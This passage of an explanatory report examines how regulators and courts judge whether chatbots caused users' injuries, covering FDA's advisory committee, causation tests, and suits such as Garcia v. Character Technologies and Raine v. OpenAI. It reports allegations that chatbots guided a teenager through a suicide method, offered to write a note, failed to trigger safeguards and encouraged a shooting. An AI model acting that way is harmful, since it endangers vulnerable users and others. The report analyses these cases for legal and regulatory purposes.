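| RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | No |

In the United States, only the laws that apply to medical devices would require a report of a single case. A developer could comply with all four state laws written for chatbots and advanced models without ever filing a report about an injured user.

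### FDA's advisory committee

FDA could narrow this gap for therapy chatbots. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by excluding broadly available generative AI tools from the discussion. The committee therefore gave no advice on the products involved in most of the published cases.

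FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. Members recommended monitoring the product after release for changes in the model's performance, overuse, and drift into uses the maker did not intend. They also wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report adverse events. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that, for children and adolescents, the committee discussed monitoring adverse events both in trials and in ordinary use.

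Several speakers doubted that such monitoring could work. Celi and Hilel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that it is inadequate for products that update constantly. They asked FDA to require an interface through which independent researchers could test each model with simulated patients in crisis. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research thought that evaluating a constantly changing system was nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, proposed that developers test their own models continuously while FDA audits their methods.

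The objection is strongest for small products. Suppose a therapy chatbot has 50,000 users, its maker replaces the model every three months, and each version causes a psychosis in one user in 100,000. The expected number of cases per version is

50,000 / 100,000 = 0.5,

so most versions would be gone before anyone had seen a single case. With 800 million users, the same risk would produce 8,000 cases, enough to compare versions even if most went unreported. Ordinary monitoring is thus most feasible for the large general-purpose chatbots that the committee left out. It would require every report to name the model version, as in IMDRF's chest X-ray example.

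Derrick Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which makes an app for stress and relationship problems called Ash, took the opposite view. He argued that low-risk wellness products should not face overly prescriptive new rules because FDA's existing approach already deals with their main risks and has proved effective. But makers of wellness products have no duty to report injuries under device law, so the lack of reports cannot show that the present rules are working. Still, it would be excessive to regulate an app that suggests breathing exercises like a pacemaker. Zuckerman also doubted that the low-risk category is stable, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

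FDA's main steps since the meeting, the TEMPO pilot and the August discussion paper, also leave out general-purpose chatbots.

### How a court decides what caused a death

A plaintiff who sues over a chatbot must prove far more than any of the reporting laws require. Juries do not score causation with a tool such as the Naranjo scale. Courts usually start with the "but-for" test, which is met if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adds that a court must select among the many factors that contributed to an outcome, and that these decisions often rest on common sense.

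California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, uses the "substantial factor" test. The defendant's conduct must have contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way, but it need not be the only cause. This test and the but-for test usually give the same answer, because conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. They can differ when each of two causes would have been enough alone. For example, if lost sleep and a chatbot could each have produced the same psychosis, neither would count as a cause under the but-for test, but the chatbot still could under the substantial factor test.

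The standard of proof is "more likely than not", and evidence from groups of users may fall short of it even when the product does harm. If *RR* is the risk among users divided by the risk among similar non-users, then

probability that the product caused a given user's harm = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

The formula applies when *RR* is above 1, nothing else distinguishes the user, and the product causes new cases rather than only hastening ones that would have happened anyway. An *RR* of 2 gives 50%. In litigation over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, a federal appeals court applying California law held in 1995 that statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. A chatbot that raised its users' risk of suicide by half would account for one in three of the suicides among them. Families with only that evidence would all lose in court, including the third whose relatives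 died because of the chatbot, but the same evidence would give a regulator good reason to act.

The chat log could lift an individual case above 50%. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) calls the documented messages in three of the pending cases "striking". These messages are evidence of what the chatbot contributed, but the jury still has to decide what the user would have done without them.

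### Suicide as an intervening act

Negligence requires both factual causation and proximate causation, meaning a link close enough for the law to assign responsibility. Even if a chatbot's replies were a factual cause of a suicide, the defendant can argue that the user's own decision broke the chain of causation. Courts have traditionally treated a deliberate suicide as an intervening act that ends the responsibility of anyone whose earlier conduct contributed to it. Techdirt, a technology news site, considers negligence claims against AI companies over suicides "a stretch" because so many overlapping factors shape a suicide.

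A court may make an exception and hold a defendant responsible if the defendant's conduct produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse to die, or if the defendant had a special duty of care, as a psychiatric hospital does. Medical evidence is decisive for the first exception. If a chatbot brought on a psychosis and the user died while psychotic, the death looks less like a free choice, but the family must also prove what caused the psychosis.

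Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, compared its position to the singer Ozzy Osbourne's, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In the 1980s, parents sued Osbourne after their son listened to his song "Suicide Solution" and killed himself. A California court rejected their claim, noting that Osbourne had no dynamic interaction with particular listeners. That reasoning weakens the comparison considerably, because a chatbot writes each reply to one person, who may be describing a plan to die.

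### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an account by one of the family's legal teams, describes compulsive use that led to severe sleep deprivation, isolation and problems at school. It says the app failed to activate meaningful safeguards when he expressed suicidal thoughts, and calls his death the "predictable result" of the defendants' conduct.

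In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling made no finding about cause. Goldman shows in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that, on cause, the failure-to-warn claim needed only Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. At trial she would have had to prove first that a warning would have reached her and changed what she did, and second that her son would then have lived. Goldman, a law professor who thinks the decision wrong, questions the first point because her son was the one using the app.

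The ruling also affected which cause the family had to prove. Conway treated the app as a product only as far as the claims arose from defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas it expressed. A jury would then have had to decide whether Setzer would have lived if the app had been built differently, which is harder to answer from a chat log than whether a particular message hurt him. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. This objection has merit for assessing cause, because a missing safeguard does harm only through the conversations it would have stopped.

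Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. Tech Justice Law writes that the judge rejected this argument because the output lacks the human intent needed for speech. Goldman's account is more cautious and probably more accurate, since the court said only that it was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage".

The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case before a jury heard it, along with related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Calvert's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) names the company's two founders and Google's parent, Alphabet, among the defendants likely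 to settle.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT guided their son through a method of suicide and offered to help write a note. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to the company's evidence, summarised in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), Raine told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He also wrote that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and been ignored.

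His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they do not settle the but-for test, because a person can live with such thoughts for years. The law also generally holds a defendant responsible for injuring someone who was already vulnerable. The LiverTox instructions for the Naranjo scale similarly distinguish a risk factor from an alternative cause. The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT often replied appropriately, but not what effect its other replies had. An assessor would want to know when each kind of reply was given, and above all what ChatGPT wrote in his last days.

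OpenAI also argues in its court filing, quoted by TechSpot, that the harm was "caused or contributed to" by Raine's misuse or unintended use of ChatGPT. The company's terms of service forbid users to seek advice on self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. The filing's wording happens to match the American device rules. Under those rules, user error is one of the ways a device can contribute to an injury, so the maker has to report it, whereas in court misuse is a defence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* notes that OpenAI also questioned how far any "cause" can be attributed to the death.

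The case is still pending. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court order, lists it among the suits proposed for joint handling, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the coordinated proceeding is now in San Francisco. In an early organisational step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Joint handling could help with general causation, since evidence on how GPT-4o was trained is relevant to many of the cases, but specific causation has to be decided person by person.

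The number of lawsuits is growing. Psychiatric Times (2026) counted at least ten against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025, involving seven users who had died by suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed against OpenAI on two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. Bowen Wan's parents sued in the same month.

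The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can generally win such a case by proving that the claims were misleading, without proving that they caused any particular user's injury. A win for the states would therefore provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT caused the deaths cited in their complaints.

Some suits concern harm to third parties. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This defence could succeed even if ChatGPT's replies were a factual cause of the shooting. In the Soelberg case, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause one suit while related state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's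 *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Two courts may therefore judge ChatGPT's part in the same deaths, and they could disagree about it, as clinicians often do when they assess cause.

The law also offers little for some harms that clinicians take seriously. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that tort law, which covers civil wrongs, emphasises physical injury and has fewer remedies for purely emotional harm, such as depression in a user isolated by a companion chatbot. Court records will therefore overrepresent deaths, as newspapers do.

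### Why a report or a settlement is not a finding

A company that files a report has decided only that a link is possible enough to meet the reporting threshold. FDA's device rules state that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event. Without such protection, companies would have a strong reason not to report doubtful cases, and safety signals usually begin with those cases.

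A settlement is even weaker evidence of cause. A company may settle because it expects to lose, but it may also want to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the disclosure of internal documents. A family may accept because a trial would be slow and painful. American courts generally do not admit a settlement as proof that the defendant was liable. An incident database should therefore record the settlement of *Garcia* as an outcome of the lawsuit and leave its entry on cause unchanged.

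### Who holds the logs

The developer normally holds the most complete record, including any hidden instructions and the model version. A living user can usually export the visible conversations, and relatives may find them on a dead user's phone or computer. A treating doctor sees only what the patient agrees to show. The reporting laws do little to change who can see these records, and SB 243's reports can never support an assessment of one person because the law bans personal information in them.

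A lawsuit gives a plaintiff power to obtain chat logs that a doctor assessing the same user would not have. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to the lawyers of his former girlfriend, who said he was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. The company had about a week to comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

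Lawyers in a case can read chats that outsiders cannot. In *Raine*, OpenAI argued that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively, and gave the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says this was to protect sensitive evidence, and a December 2025 update says that the family wanted to keep only a selected portion sealed. Both sides were thus asking the public to accept a reading of conversations that outsiders could not yet check in full. Privacy is a good reason not to publish a dead teenager's messages, but a court or regulator could still let a few independent clinicians read them in confidence, along with the medical records, and publish only their judgment and reasons.
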